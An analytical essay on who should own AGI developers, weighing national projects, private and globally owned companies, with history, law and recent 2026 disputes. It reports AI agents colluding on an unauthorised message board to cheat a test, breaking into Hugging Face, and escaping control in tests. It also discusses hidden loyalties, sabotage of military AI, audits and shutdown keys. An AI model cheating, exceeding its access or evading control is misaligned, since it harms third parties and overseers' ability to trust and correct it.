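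Several companies can check each other only if none gets far ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could grow even if every company followed the same path. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every four months, a company with a one-month lead has AI about 19% more capable than its rivals' AI. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI twice as capable. If capability doubles every two weeks, its AI is more than four times as capable.

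Davidson and Hadshar propose a limit on such leads. The leader would have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best model. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as extra computing. The leader would keep an advantage, but competitors could start closer to its level.

### Bostrom's dual veto

Bostrom thinks his model may make an extreme concentration of power less likely because the company and the government must both agree to a system, which he calls "a kind of dual veto". He adds that a company is part of civil society, with more openness and more established legal rules than a project run by "the security state".

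This argument works equally well for a privately held company under the same regulations, so it supports private ownership more than worldwide shareholding.

A second veto could make it harder for a president to seize power. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a president would try to use AGI to do so. Under a national project, he already controls the AGI. If he needs a company's help, and there is only a 10% chance that its leaders would give it, the chance that he tries and gets the AGI falls to 1%. This assumes that the company is free to refuse and that he can't get AGI elsewhere.

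#### When the two disagree

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested whether a company can veto government uses of its AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers would be useful to anyone planning to seize power.

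Anthropic didn't give way. But OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon just hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). Whatever OpenAI agreed to, the government had another company to turn to. When there are several companies, one can refuse to take part in something, but it can't prevent the government from doing it.

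A single AGI company could prevent the government from seizing power, but it could also defy the government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that a government with only one capable AI supplier would have no leverage over that supplier, and would be left without capable AI if it excluded it. Having several companies therefore strengthens the government's veto and weakens each company's, while having only one does the opposite. Bostrom's dual veto requires both vetoes to be strong, which may be hard to arrange.

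#### When the two collude

If the president and the company's leaders want the same thing, letting either of them veto a power grab is no safer than giving the veto to only one. A president might install an ally at the company, or its chief executive might offer help with an election in exchange for freedom from regulation. If the chance that the company would help a president seize power rose from 10% to 90%, its veto would provide almost no protection.

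Bostrom's answer to fast-moving AI makes it more likely that a few people could seize power. He says his model may need an "unusually close coupling" between company and government because ordinary regulation would be too slow. This might include regular meetings with the president when the stakes are high. Such coupling would help officials understand what the company was doing, but it would also bring the company closer to the president, which is Davidson and Hadshar's third route to concentrated power. If senators and judges owned shares, as Bostrom hopes, they would also have a financial reason to tolerate this arrangement when it was profitable.

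An oversight body that reported to both parties in Congress, as well as to the president, would reduce the risk of a few people seizing power, while a task force that answered only to the White House would probably increase it.

#### When one can coerce the other

A company's veto is also weak if using it would ruin the company. The government did more to Anthropic than cancel a contract. It ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

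In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled these measures illegal. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, and she called their record of reasons "slim". A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a separate decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that one of the three judges dissented.

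Anthropic could go to court, and it won part of what it wanted. The director of a national project who refused the same request would have had much less protection, because the president could have replaced him. But Lin's ruling came six months after the dispute began, which could be too late if AI were advancing very fast. A company that had less money or depended mainly on military contracts might have given in.

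The dispute also tested Forethought's 2025 recommendation that AI companies write limits on government use into their contracts. Forethought gave this advice partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The government indeed couldn't change the terms alone, but it could still punish the supplier for keeping them.

A company could also coerce the government. If the armed forces relied on one company's AI, the company could threaten to withdraw it or secretly make it perform badly. Forethought therefore recommends that the military buy AI from several independent developers, and that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup.

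#### When the company doesn't ask

A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that it didn't address the possibility of a company using its AGI to try to take over the world. Bostrom replied that the host government could guard against this by watching AGI companies closely, and that people in a government laboratory might try the same thing. He thought the double veto might give his model some advantage, but called the issue complicated.

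The reply is correct about government laboratories. In one of Forethought's imaginary scenarios, the head of a US national project turns the military's AI against the president who appointed him. But the reply doesn't show that a veto would stop such a company. A company that needs the government's permission to sell a product lawfully could still plant a hidden loyalty in an internal system without that permission. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the most likely people to plant one, and thinks private chief executives may find it especially easy to demand obedient systems.

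The disagreement can be written as a short inequality. Let *p* be the chance that a president tries to seize power with AGI, *q* the chance that a company would willingly help him, and *c* the chance that he could force it to help if it refused. The company's veto then reduces the risk by

*p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)

A regulated company is safer only if that reduction is larger than *r*, the extra risk that the company's leaders would seize power by themselves, compared with the leaders of a national project. With *p* and *q* at 10% and *c* at 50%, the reduction is 4.5 percentage points, but nobody knows the real values. People who fear presidents more than founders will think *p* is large and *r* is small, and will agree with Bostrom, while people who fear founders more will disagree.

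### The East India Company

A private company has governed an empire before. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765, after the company had defeated his army, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, where about 20 million people lived. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), which compares the East India Company with today's AI companies, recounts that it raised armies and administered justice before the Crown stepped in. According to Common Dreams, the company's army eventually had more than 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as England's own forces.

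The East India Company's ownership was broad for its time. Well over a thousand people held shares, including investors in the Netherlands, and they elected 24 directors every year. Anyone with at least £500 of stock had one vote, however much they owned, though rich shareholders got round this by lending stock to friends before elections. On paper, these shareholders had much more power than Meta's or Anthropic's have now.

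They still couldn't control the Company's officials in Bengal, many of whom were making private fortunes. A letter from London took about six months to arrive. The shareholders also had little reason to protect the people the Company taxed. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people in Bengal, and perhaps many more, yet the Company collected more revenue there in 1771 than in 1768.

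Parliament was slow to act. Many of its members owned shares, and from 1767 the Company paid the government £400,000 a year. Parliament gained leverage over the Company only when it ran short of money in 1772 and had to ask for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of Bengal, created a supreme court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about governing India. That year Parliament also passed the Tea Act, which helped the Company sell its surplus tea in America. Talking Points Memo calls that law essentially a bailout.

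In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed to transfer control of the East India Company to commissioners named by Parliament. His opponents objected that his allies would get the Company's jobs and money, and King George III persuaded the House of Lords to reject the bill. People who fear a national AGI project similarly worry that taking power from a company may hand it to whoever runs the government.

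William Pitt's India Act of 1784 instead divided control of the East India Company. A Board of Control, made up of ministers and other senior politicians, could overrule the company's directors on government, war and revenue. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments.

This dual control protected Britain, in that the Company never turned its army on London, but it did much less for Indians. The 1784 Act declared conquest in India contrary to the nation's wishes and honour, but the Company conquered most of its territory afterwards, and its army grew much larger. Some governors-general started wars before London could stop them. London recalled Richard Wellesley in 1805 after several years of expansion, but kept most of what he had taken. Neither the directors nor the ministers answered to the Indians they ruled. An American AGI company and the American government could likewise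 check each other without protecting anyone abroad.

The comparison is misleading in some ways. The Company governed territory on the other side of the world. An American AI company has no army or subjects, and its leaders and many of its data centres are within reach of the American police. But if AI worked much faster than officials could, the officials might be as far behind events as ministers in London once were.

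In other ways the Company was easier to restrain than an AGI company might be. It needed Parliament to renew its charter about every 20 years, and Parliament used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to end its trading monopolies. American companies normally have permanent charters, though Congress could create a similar power by requiring AGI developers to hold a licence that expires. Unlike the Company, a very profitable AGI company might never need a rescue loan. An army of obedient machines also wouldn't rebel, whereas many of the Company's human soldiers did in 1857, and the Crown took over its government of India the following year.

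### The checks left when a leader acts in bad faith

Dividing power is useful only if the pieces can work separately. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats this as a "hitting-set" problem. Each way a country could recover from an attempted seizure of power depends on certain people or systems. A group that can disable at least one necessary part of every way can defeat them all, and the danger grows as the group needed to do this gets smaller.

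| | National project | Privately held company | Globally owned company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader who might act in bad faith** | The president or the project's director | The founder or chief executive | The founder or chief executive |
| **Checks inside** | Staff, inspectors general and any safety board | The board, staff and investors | The board and staff, and shareholders if founders don't control the votes |
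| **Checks outside** | Congress, courts, voters and the states | The host government, courts, competitors and suppliers | The same, plus governments with data centres on their territory |
| **Main weakness** | Many checks depend on people the president commands or can dismiss | Outsiders may not know what the company can do | Founders may hold most of the votes |

Under a national project, many ways of recovering from a seizure of power would depend on the president. He commands the military, his officials enforce court orders, and he can dismiss most of the people running the project. Congress can cut off funds or remove him from office, but only if it knows what is happening, and most members didn't know about the atomic bomb project during World War II. If AI replaced the project's staff, a president and a few officials might defeat almost every check.

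The head of a private company starts with much less power than the government, which already has an army, but fewer people may be watching. If AI had replaced the company's researchers, they could no longer settle a dispute by threatening to quit, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. The main checks would then be competitors and the government, which might not know how capable the company's AI had become.

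Worldwide ownership adds a little protection against a seizure of power. A listed company must publish accounts, so outsiders might notice unexplained spending, and foreign governments could cut off data centres on their own territory. But even shareholders with enough votes to remove a founder would need a court or the police if he refused to leave.

A secret national project is therefore probably the easiest of the three for a sitting president to abuse, and a private company with a long lead the easiest for a founder. Keeping several developers similarly capable would do more to prevent either kind of abuse than selling the company's shares around the world. Competition wouldn't fully solve the problem, though. The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) argues that AI companies' valuations make sense only if one of them becomes a monopoly, and that if none does, they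 will compete for power with each other and with the state, perhaps more intensely.

### Evidence that would change the comparison

Better audits would reduce the danger from every type of owner. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model only as a customer would, failed. This suggests that an outside auditor's access may matter as much as its skill. In harder tests, a developer with much better AI than the auditors' would train a model to be secretly loyal to someone. Those tests would show whether a government could check a company that was far ahead.

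It would also help if developers measured how long they could keep going after a staff walkout and told outside overseers. If they could last only a few days, employees would still have something like the power that OpenAI's employees had in 2023. If their AI could continue the research for months, both companies and governments would have lost one of their best internal checks. Developers could also measure and report the gap between their best internal system and the best one available to anyone else.

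Much of the disagreement over a president's power depends on whether he obeys the courts. If the government complied with a final ruling for an AI company on a matter the government considered vital to national security, Bostrom's company veto would look stronger. If it ignored the ruling or kept finding other ways to punish the company, *c* in the inequality would be close to 1, and a private owner would offer little more protection than a government department.

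## Whether the host government would respect the owners' rights

Foreigners who buy shares in an American AGI company face what economists call a commitment problem. They depend on the US government to leave the company alone once it succeeds. The government has good reasons to promise this early on, when it wants investors to pay for chips and data centres. After the AGI works, the company is worth far more to the government and the investors are much less useful, so the government may no longer have good reason to keep its promise.

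In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain", in which a government offers a foreign company good terms to dig a mine, then demands more once the company has paid for it and can't take it away. Governments usually restrain themselves because they want other companies to invest later. This restraint might be weaker with AGI, since a government that controlled a system able to do most intellectual work might not expect to need foreign investment again.

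Suppose a Norwegian fund thinks there is a 30% chance that the government would seize a successful AGI company, and expects it to pay the owners a fifth of the company's value. That risk reduces the value of success to the fund by 24% (0.3 × 0.8). For a Chinese state fund that sees a 90% chance of losing everything, the reduction is 90%. Bostrom hopes that shares will make rival powers less desperate to compete, but investors from those powers have the least reason to trust a promise to respect their rights.

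### Property law or a treaty

Bostrom argues that American property law would protect foreign owners better than a treaty. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but if Congress later passes a conflicting statute, American courts follow the statute under the last-in-time rule. Some treaties also have no effect in US courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. Other countries could still complain that the United States had broken the treaty, but American courts would not enforce it.

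The Fifth Amendment forbids the US government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and Congress can't override it with a statute. The Supreme Court applied this protection to a foreign owner in 1931, when a Russian company sought payment for shipbuilding contracts that the government had requisitioned during World War I.

One of Bostrom's examples supports both halves of his argument. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux by treaty, but Congress took the land less than ten years later, after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation under the Fifth Amendment, and the Sioux won more than $100 million. They have refused the money, now about $2 billion, because they want the land back. A country that had bought AGI shares to have a say in the technology might likewise not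 accept money as a substitute.

Another of Bostrom's examples is worse for his case than he suggests, because it shows that owners can be right about the Constitution and still go unpaid. In 1933 Congress cancelled promises to repay debts in gold. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court said that Congress had no right to break the promise in the government's own bonds, but it gave the bondholder nothing because he hadn't shown any loss. Bostrom mistakenly describes the ruling as upholding the cancellation because Congress has power over the currency.

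Foreign governments may have weaker rights than private investors. Bostrom says they could sue as shareholders. But in a 2002 case against Libya, a federal appeals court held that a foreign state isn't a "person" with a constitutional right to due process. Norway's state fund might therefore find it harder to challenge a seizure than a private Norwegian investor with the same shares.

### Losses that don't count as a taking

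The government can also badly harm shareholders without taking their property in the legal sense, in which case it owes them no compensation.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze foreigners' assets after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The owners still own their shares but can't sell them, vote them or collect dividends. American courts have generally not treated a freeze as a taking, even when it lasts for years. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and in 2024 Congress authorised the president to confiscate the part held in the United States. A Chinese fund with a large stake in AGI Corp would be most likely to lose the use of its shares during a confrontation between China and the United States, which is when Bostrom most wants China to have a stake.

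The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block a foreign purchase or undo it years later. In 2019 it told the Chinese company Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr because of concerns about users' personal data. Kunlun got about $600 million, more than twice what it had paid. A forced sale may not ruin the owner financially, but it ends the owner's influence over the company. Courts can make the government show a foreign owner the unclassified evidence, but by law they can't review the president's decision to order a sale.

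Export controls can hurt American and foreign shareholders alike. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company took both offline. The shareholders kept full ownership of the company, but it couldn't sell its best products while the order lasted. The order didn't end Anthropic's business, and the company released successors to both models in November. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies.

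Taxes are even harder to challenge, because courts almost never treat a tax as a taking. During World War II, the top US tax rate on excess profits reached 95%. Congress can also single out foreign investors. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to raise taxes by up to 20 percentage points on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair, though the Senate dropped the provision. Bostrom wants the government to promise not to impose punitive taxes on an AGI company, but one Congress can't stop a later one from changing the tax code.

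### What the government would pay for control

If the government openly took an AGI company and had the legal authority to do so, the owners probably couldn't stop it in court and could only sue for payment afterwards. The Supreme Court set out this rule in 1984 in a case about Monsanto, a pesticide maker. It also ruled that trade secrets count as property, and a model's weights would presumably count too.

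The government might pay surprisingly little to seize control of an AI company. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could seize all of them for $200 million, or get control by seizing 51% for $102 million. At Anthropic, it might need to seize only two shares, the trust's Class T share and the founders' Class F share, which together control the company but carry no claim on its profits.

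Porcaro doubts that a court would price these two shares at zero, since control of Anthropic is worth something. But he thinks the price could be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking when he wrote. The other shareholders would keep their shares, and Anthropic had already warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests. He admits that a court might be sceptical of such a novel seizure, and that engineers might leave.

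American courts usually measure compensation by what the owner loses, not by what the government gains, which strengthens his argument. The founders would lose a share that pays no dividends, while the government might gain control of the most powerful AI in the world. Arrangements that let founders keep control while selling most of the profits could therefore make that control cheaper for the government to seize.

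Even owners of ordinary shares might get too little, because courts normally base compensation on the market price on the day of the taking. Suppose a company would be worth $20 trillion with AGI and $1 trillion without it, and investors put the chance of success at 10%. Its market value would be about $2.9 trillion. If government officials inside the company learned before investors did that the AGI already worked, the government could pay $2.9 trillion for a company worth $20 trillion. Bostrom thinks fast progress may require close government monitoring, which would give officials that early knowledge.

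The United States took control of AIG, a very large listed insurer, in 2008, when it demanded almost 80% of the company in return for an $85 billion rescue loan. A judge later found that the government had no legal power to demand the shares, but he awarded the other shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court then set aside his finding and ruled that only AIG itself could have brought the claim, which its board had declined to do. If the government had appointed an AGI company's board, that board would be even less likely to sue the government.

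### What owners and partners received in earlier cases

#### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain was researching an atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project began, and it pooled its work with the Americans under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use the bomb against anyone else, or share its secrets with other countries, without each other's consent. Churchill let the US president decide what share of any commercial benefits Britain should get. In a memorandum signed at Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944, the two men also agreed that military and commercial cooperation would continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it.

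Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 with the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret. Roosevelt had died, and American officials couldn't find their copy of the Hyde Park memorandum.

Britain received no compensation. In January 1948 it gave up its right to veto the use of the bomb in exchange for a limited flow of technical information. It tested its own bomb in 1952, and Congress permitted close cooperation again in 1958. Britain did keep the knowledge of its scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned home.

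Bostrom uses this history to show that American promises to other countries can be short-lived. The Senate never voted on either document, so the history is weak evidence about treaties. But it illustrates the commitment problem well, because the United States needed British scientists less in 1946, when it had the bomb, than in 1943.

#### The Suez Canal Company

The Suez Canal Company was registered in Egypt and run from Paris. The British government owned about 44% of it, and private investors, mostly French, held much of the rest. Its right to operate the canal was due to end in 1968. On 26 July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company. He promised shareholders the previous day's closing price on the Paris stock exchange, but only after Egypt had received all the company's assets, including those abroad.

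Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn, then withdrew under heavy American pressure. In July 1958, after mediation by the World Bank, Egypt agreed to pay the shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, then about $81 million, in instalments. They never got the canal back, but they kept the company's assets outside Egypt, and the company became an investment business.

The owners did fairly well financially but lost control completely. Two major military powers couldn't reverse the seizure because a stronger country wanted them to stop. If the United States seized an AGI company, no stronger country could step in.

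#### The Bank for International Settlements

Governments founded the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, in Switzerland in 1930. By 2000 private investors held about 14% of its shares, which paid dividends but gave them no votes. The bank decided that owners seeking a profit didn't fit its public role. In January 2001 it changed its statutes and forced the private investors to sell it their shares for 16,000 Swiss francs each.

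Several former shareholders took the bank to an arbitration tribunal in The Hague set up under a 1930 international agreement. The tribunal ruled in 2002 that the purchase was lawful but the price too low, and in 2003 it raised the price by about half, to 23,977.56 francs a share. The bank paid the difference to all the former private shareholders, including those who hadn't sued.

These owners did better than the British or the Suez shareholders, through a tribunal based on a treaty. That counts against Bostrom's preference for national property law, since judges not appointed by any single government may be more willing to rule against a powerful defendant. But this case was easy because the shareholders had no control to lose, so money could fully compensate them, and a bank for central banks could hardly refuse to pay its debts. A tribunal would find it much harder to make the United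 States give back an AGI company.

### What the Pentagon did to Anthropic

In 2026 the US government showed how much pressure it can put on an AI company without owning any of it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the appeals court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that kind of term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

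Anthropic said that the government had previously reserved the designation for US adversaries and had never applied it to an American company. It also read the law as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and as requiring Hegseth to choose the least restrictive way of protecting the supply chain. Roytburg reports that by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models.

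The two court rulings rested on different grounds. Judge Lin ruled against the government's broader measures largely because they violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the D.C. Circuit's decision for the Pentagon, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

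The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

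The owners came out of the dispute much richer. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion in June and went public in November at a higher valuation, so investors evidently didn't expect the government to destroy the company. Its prospectus did warn that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the prospectus also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's views on safety.

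This is less encouraging for Bostrom than it looks. The government never tried to take Anthropic's shares, so the case didn't test the Fifth Amendment. Anthropic's main victory rested on its right to criticise the government, which wouldn't help a foreign shareholder whose stake the president had frozen. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers. It might have gone further than a procurement ban if Anthropic had been the only company with AGI.

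### Protections against seizure

Bostrom knows that promises might not be enough, and suggests several ways to make a seizure more costly or less useful to the government.

#### Influential co-investors

International companies that build expensive projects in countries with unreliable courts often bring in prominent local families as partners, who then have a reason to defend the project. Bostrom suggests giving America's political and business elites a similar stake in AGI companies. Weapons makers protect themselves partly by placing factories in important political districts. But he expects AGI companies to employ few people and perhaps be blamed for mass unemployment, so they would need powerful shareholders instead.

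This is the easiest protection to arrange, because only the company and its investors have to agree. But federal ethics rules would limit its effect. Most executive branch officials must stay out of decisions that affect their own investments, and a federal judge who directly owns even one share in a company can't hear its case. The president and members of Congress don't face the same ban, so the shares would give them a financial reason to protect the company but would disqualify some judges and officials from decisions about it.

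A powerful investor may also have interests that conflict with the company's. Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic by June 2026 and committed up to $25 billion more. Roytburg cites media reports that Amazon's researchers got information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rewording a question, and that their report to the White House led to the export controls. Amazon may have been sincerely worried, but it also sells models that compete with Anthropic's.

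In a national emergency, having American co-owners would probably not protect the foreign shareholders who most need protection. American shareholders would resist a seizure of the whole company, but they would have much less reason to resist one aimed only at foreigners. If the government made Chinese and Gulf investors sell their shares cheaply, American investors could buy those shares.

#### Assets in several countries

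A company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad, so that its home government couldn't seize everything. The US government, which can control the export of advanced chips and models, would have to allow this, and so would the countries where the company built the data centres. The Suez case offers some support for this idea, since the shareholders kept what the company owned outside Egypt.

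Unlike a canal, a model can be copied, so if the United States seized one complete copy of the weights, it would have the AGI even if ten more copies were abroad. It would lose only the foreign computing power. A company could prevent such a seizure by keeping the weights entirely outside the United States, but no American government is likely to accept that for a technology with so much military power.

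Each extra site also gives spies another target and another government the chance to seize assets. If the United States paused the company's work for safety reasons, a foreign government could take over the local data centre and continue the work. Bostrom treats such a seizure as a last resort against American bad faith, but a government could also seize a data centre when the Americans had done nothing wrong.

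In an emergency, the US government would probably find it harder to seize data centres abroad than to override foreign shareholders' rights, because American police can't enter those data centres. It could more easily compel the company's managers. A US court can order an American company to hand over data it stores abroad, and executives who live in California would risk prison if they refused.

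#### Shutdown keys

Bostrom's most ambitious device would give foreign governments a way to switch the company off. Each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the company's data centres in the United States. The data centres would keep running only while they received at least *N* messages. To stop them,

*M* − *N* + 1

countries would have to withhold their messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut the company down. If the data centres needed all nine messages, any one country could do it.

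The United States and the company would both have to agree to switches that let a group of foreign governments cut off the company's service, and its customers would have to accept that this might happen. Forethought's proposal for an international project includes similar switches. They could also be useful if an AI escaped control, because several governments could stop it even if its owner hesitated.

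The keys would also create a serious new danger. If hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on the AI, a shutdown could kill people, and the key holders could threaten one to get something unrelated, such as lower tariffs. Hackers who stole enough keys could also shut the AI down, by blocking the holders' messages or faking their withdrawal. Requiring many key holders to agree to a shutdown would make blackmail by one country harder, but it would also make it harder for the countries to act when the United States has broken its promise.

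The keys probably wouldn't restrain the government in a national emergency. It would have soldiers and engineers inside the data centres, and it could try to disable the mechanism or copy the weights to military computers without the switch. Encrypting the weights and dividing them among several countries would help protect them in storage. But computers have to use the weights to run the model, and someone with full control of those computers might copy them then.

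The keys would therefore be better at delaying a seizure than at preventing one. A delay of a few weeks could still give other governments time to negotiate, and American officials who expected it might decide that a seizure wasn't worth it. Before relying on such a system to buy shares, a country could ask for a test in which American engineers with full access to a data centre tried to bypass the switch while foreign inspectors timed them.

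## Who answers for harm under each model

Shareholders choose to take a risk on an AI company, but the people its AI harms usually don't. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test, and the people harmed included Hugging Face employees. OpenAI is privately held, so the aftermath shows how harm is handled under private ownership. If OpenAI had been a listed company, a federal laboratory or jointly owned by several governments, different people would have had to disclose the break-in, and the victims would have had different rights.

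### The break-in and the first investigation

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint against OpenAI (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a longer report on 26 August.

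METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no payment and published its own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor had spent six days at OpenAI, according to a statement that beSpacific (2026) reposted. The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), wrote that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that this led to the attack.

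OpenAI and METR agreed in advance that the investigators could study how the agents behaved and reasoned, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach went or whether the company's remedies were adequate. A court or regulator would most want to know those last three things. METR also looked almost entirely at the week before 13 July, although the agents had used such message boards since May and the breach of OpenAI's own systems continued after that date.

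When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board can inspect the wreck and demand records without the airline's permission. Congress also bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in damages suits, which gives witnesses less reason to withhold information. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log their incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. But the companies don't have to give METR access.

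### A privately held company

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence. It would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss, and it could then recover roughly what it lost. Damages depend on the harm that happened, so a company may pay very little when it narrowly avoids causing serious harm. The victim can also settle privately, so the public may never see the evidence.

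A state attorney general has more power to uncover the facts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. According to his complaint, the company admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, but it had told the public about only 27 of these cases.

Bonta sued on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance, the legal term for interfering with rights that a whole community shares. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

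The fines could be trivial or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $5 billion if it counted a million people who had read misleading claims about safety. He also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices he objects to, and he wants a court order to stop those practices, which could matter more than the fines.

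One of the two defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, and any penalty it paid would come out of money meant for charity.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had brought a much more ambitious case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. They also rely on California's unfair competition law, which private plaintiffs, unlike Bonta, can use only if they have lost money or property. A charity can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it had to spend money responding to the threat, but that is a narrow basis for asking a judge to stop an industry.

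Other states and families have sued OpenAI over its chatbot. Lawyers filed seven suits in California in November 2025, including claims of wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). By the time Bonta sued, at least eight states had brought cases. In one of them, the Florida Attorney General is seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable, which is unusual because executives are not normally liable for their company's debts. If Florida won, chief executives would have a much stronger personal reason to be careful.

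None of these plaintiffs can dismiss anyone. Only the company's board can remove Altman, and only the Foundation can replace the board. A large enough judgment might force the board to act, but it would probably come years after the harm.

### A listed company

Victims and attorneys general can sue a listed company in the same way, and the nonprofits have sued Google and Meta. Listing adds duties to investors. A company listed in the United States must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The US attorney general can delay the report for national security reasons.

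This rule would have covered only part of the July break-in, because it concerns a company's own systems and data. The agents compromised some of OpenAI's, but if they had damaged only outsiders, a listed OpenAI might not have had to file this kind of report. The company could also have decided that five stolen datasets didn't matter to a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Anthropic's prospectus shows what listing can bring into the open. In its safety policy, the company had set a threshold for the point at which AI makes its models improve twice as fast as they otherwise would. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the relevant passage:

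- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not by what it had observed from current models.

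Anthropic made the admission in a stock market filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The admission matters beyond the stock market. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that as Claude does more of the research, parts of the process may become hard for people to understand and control.

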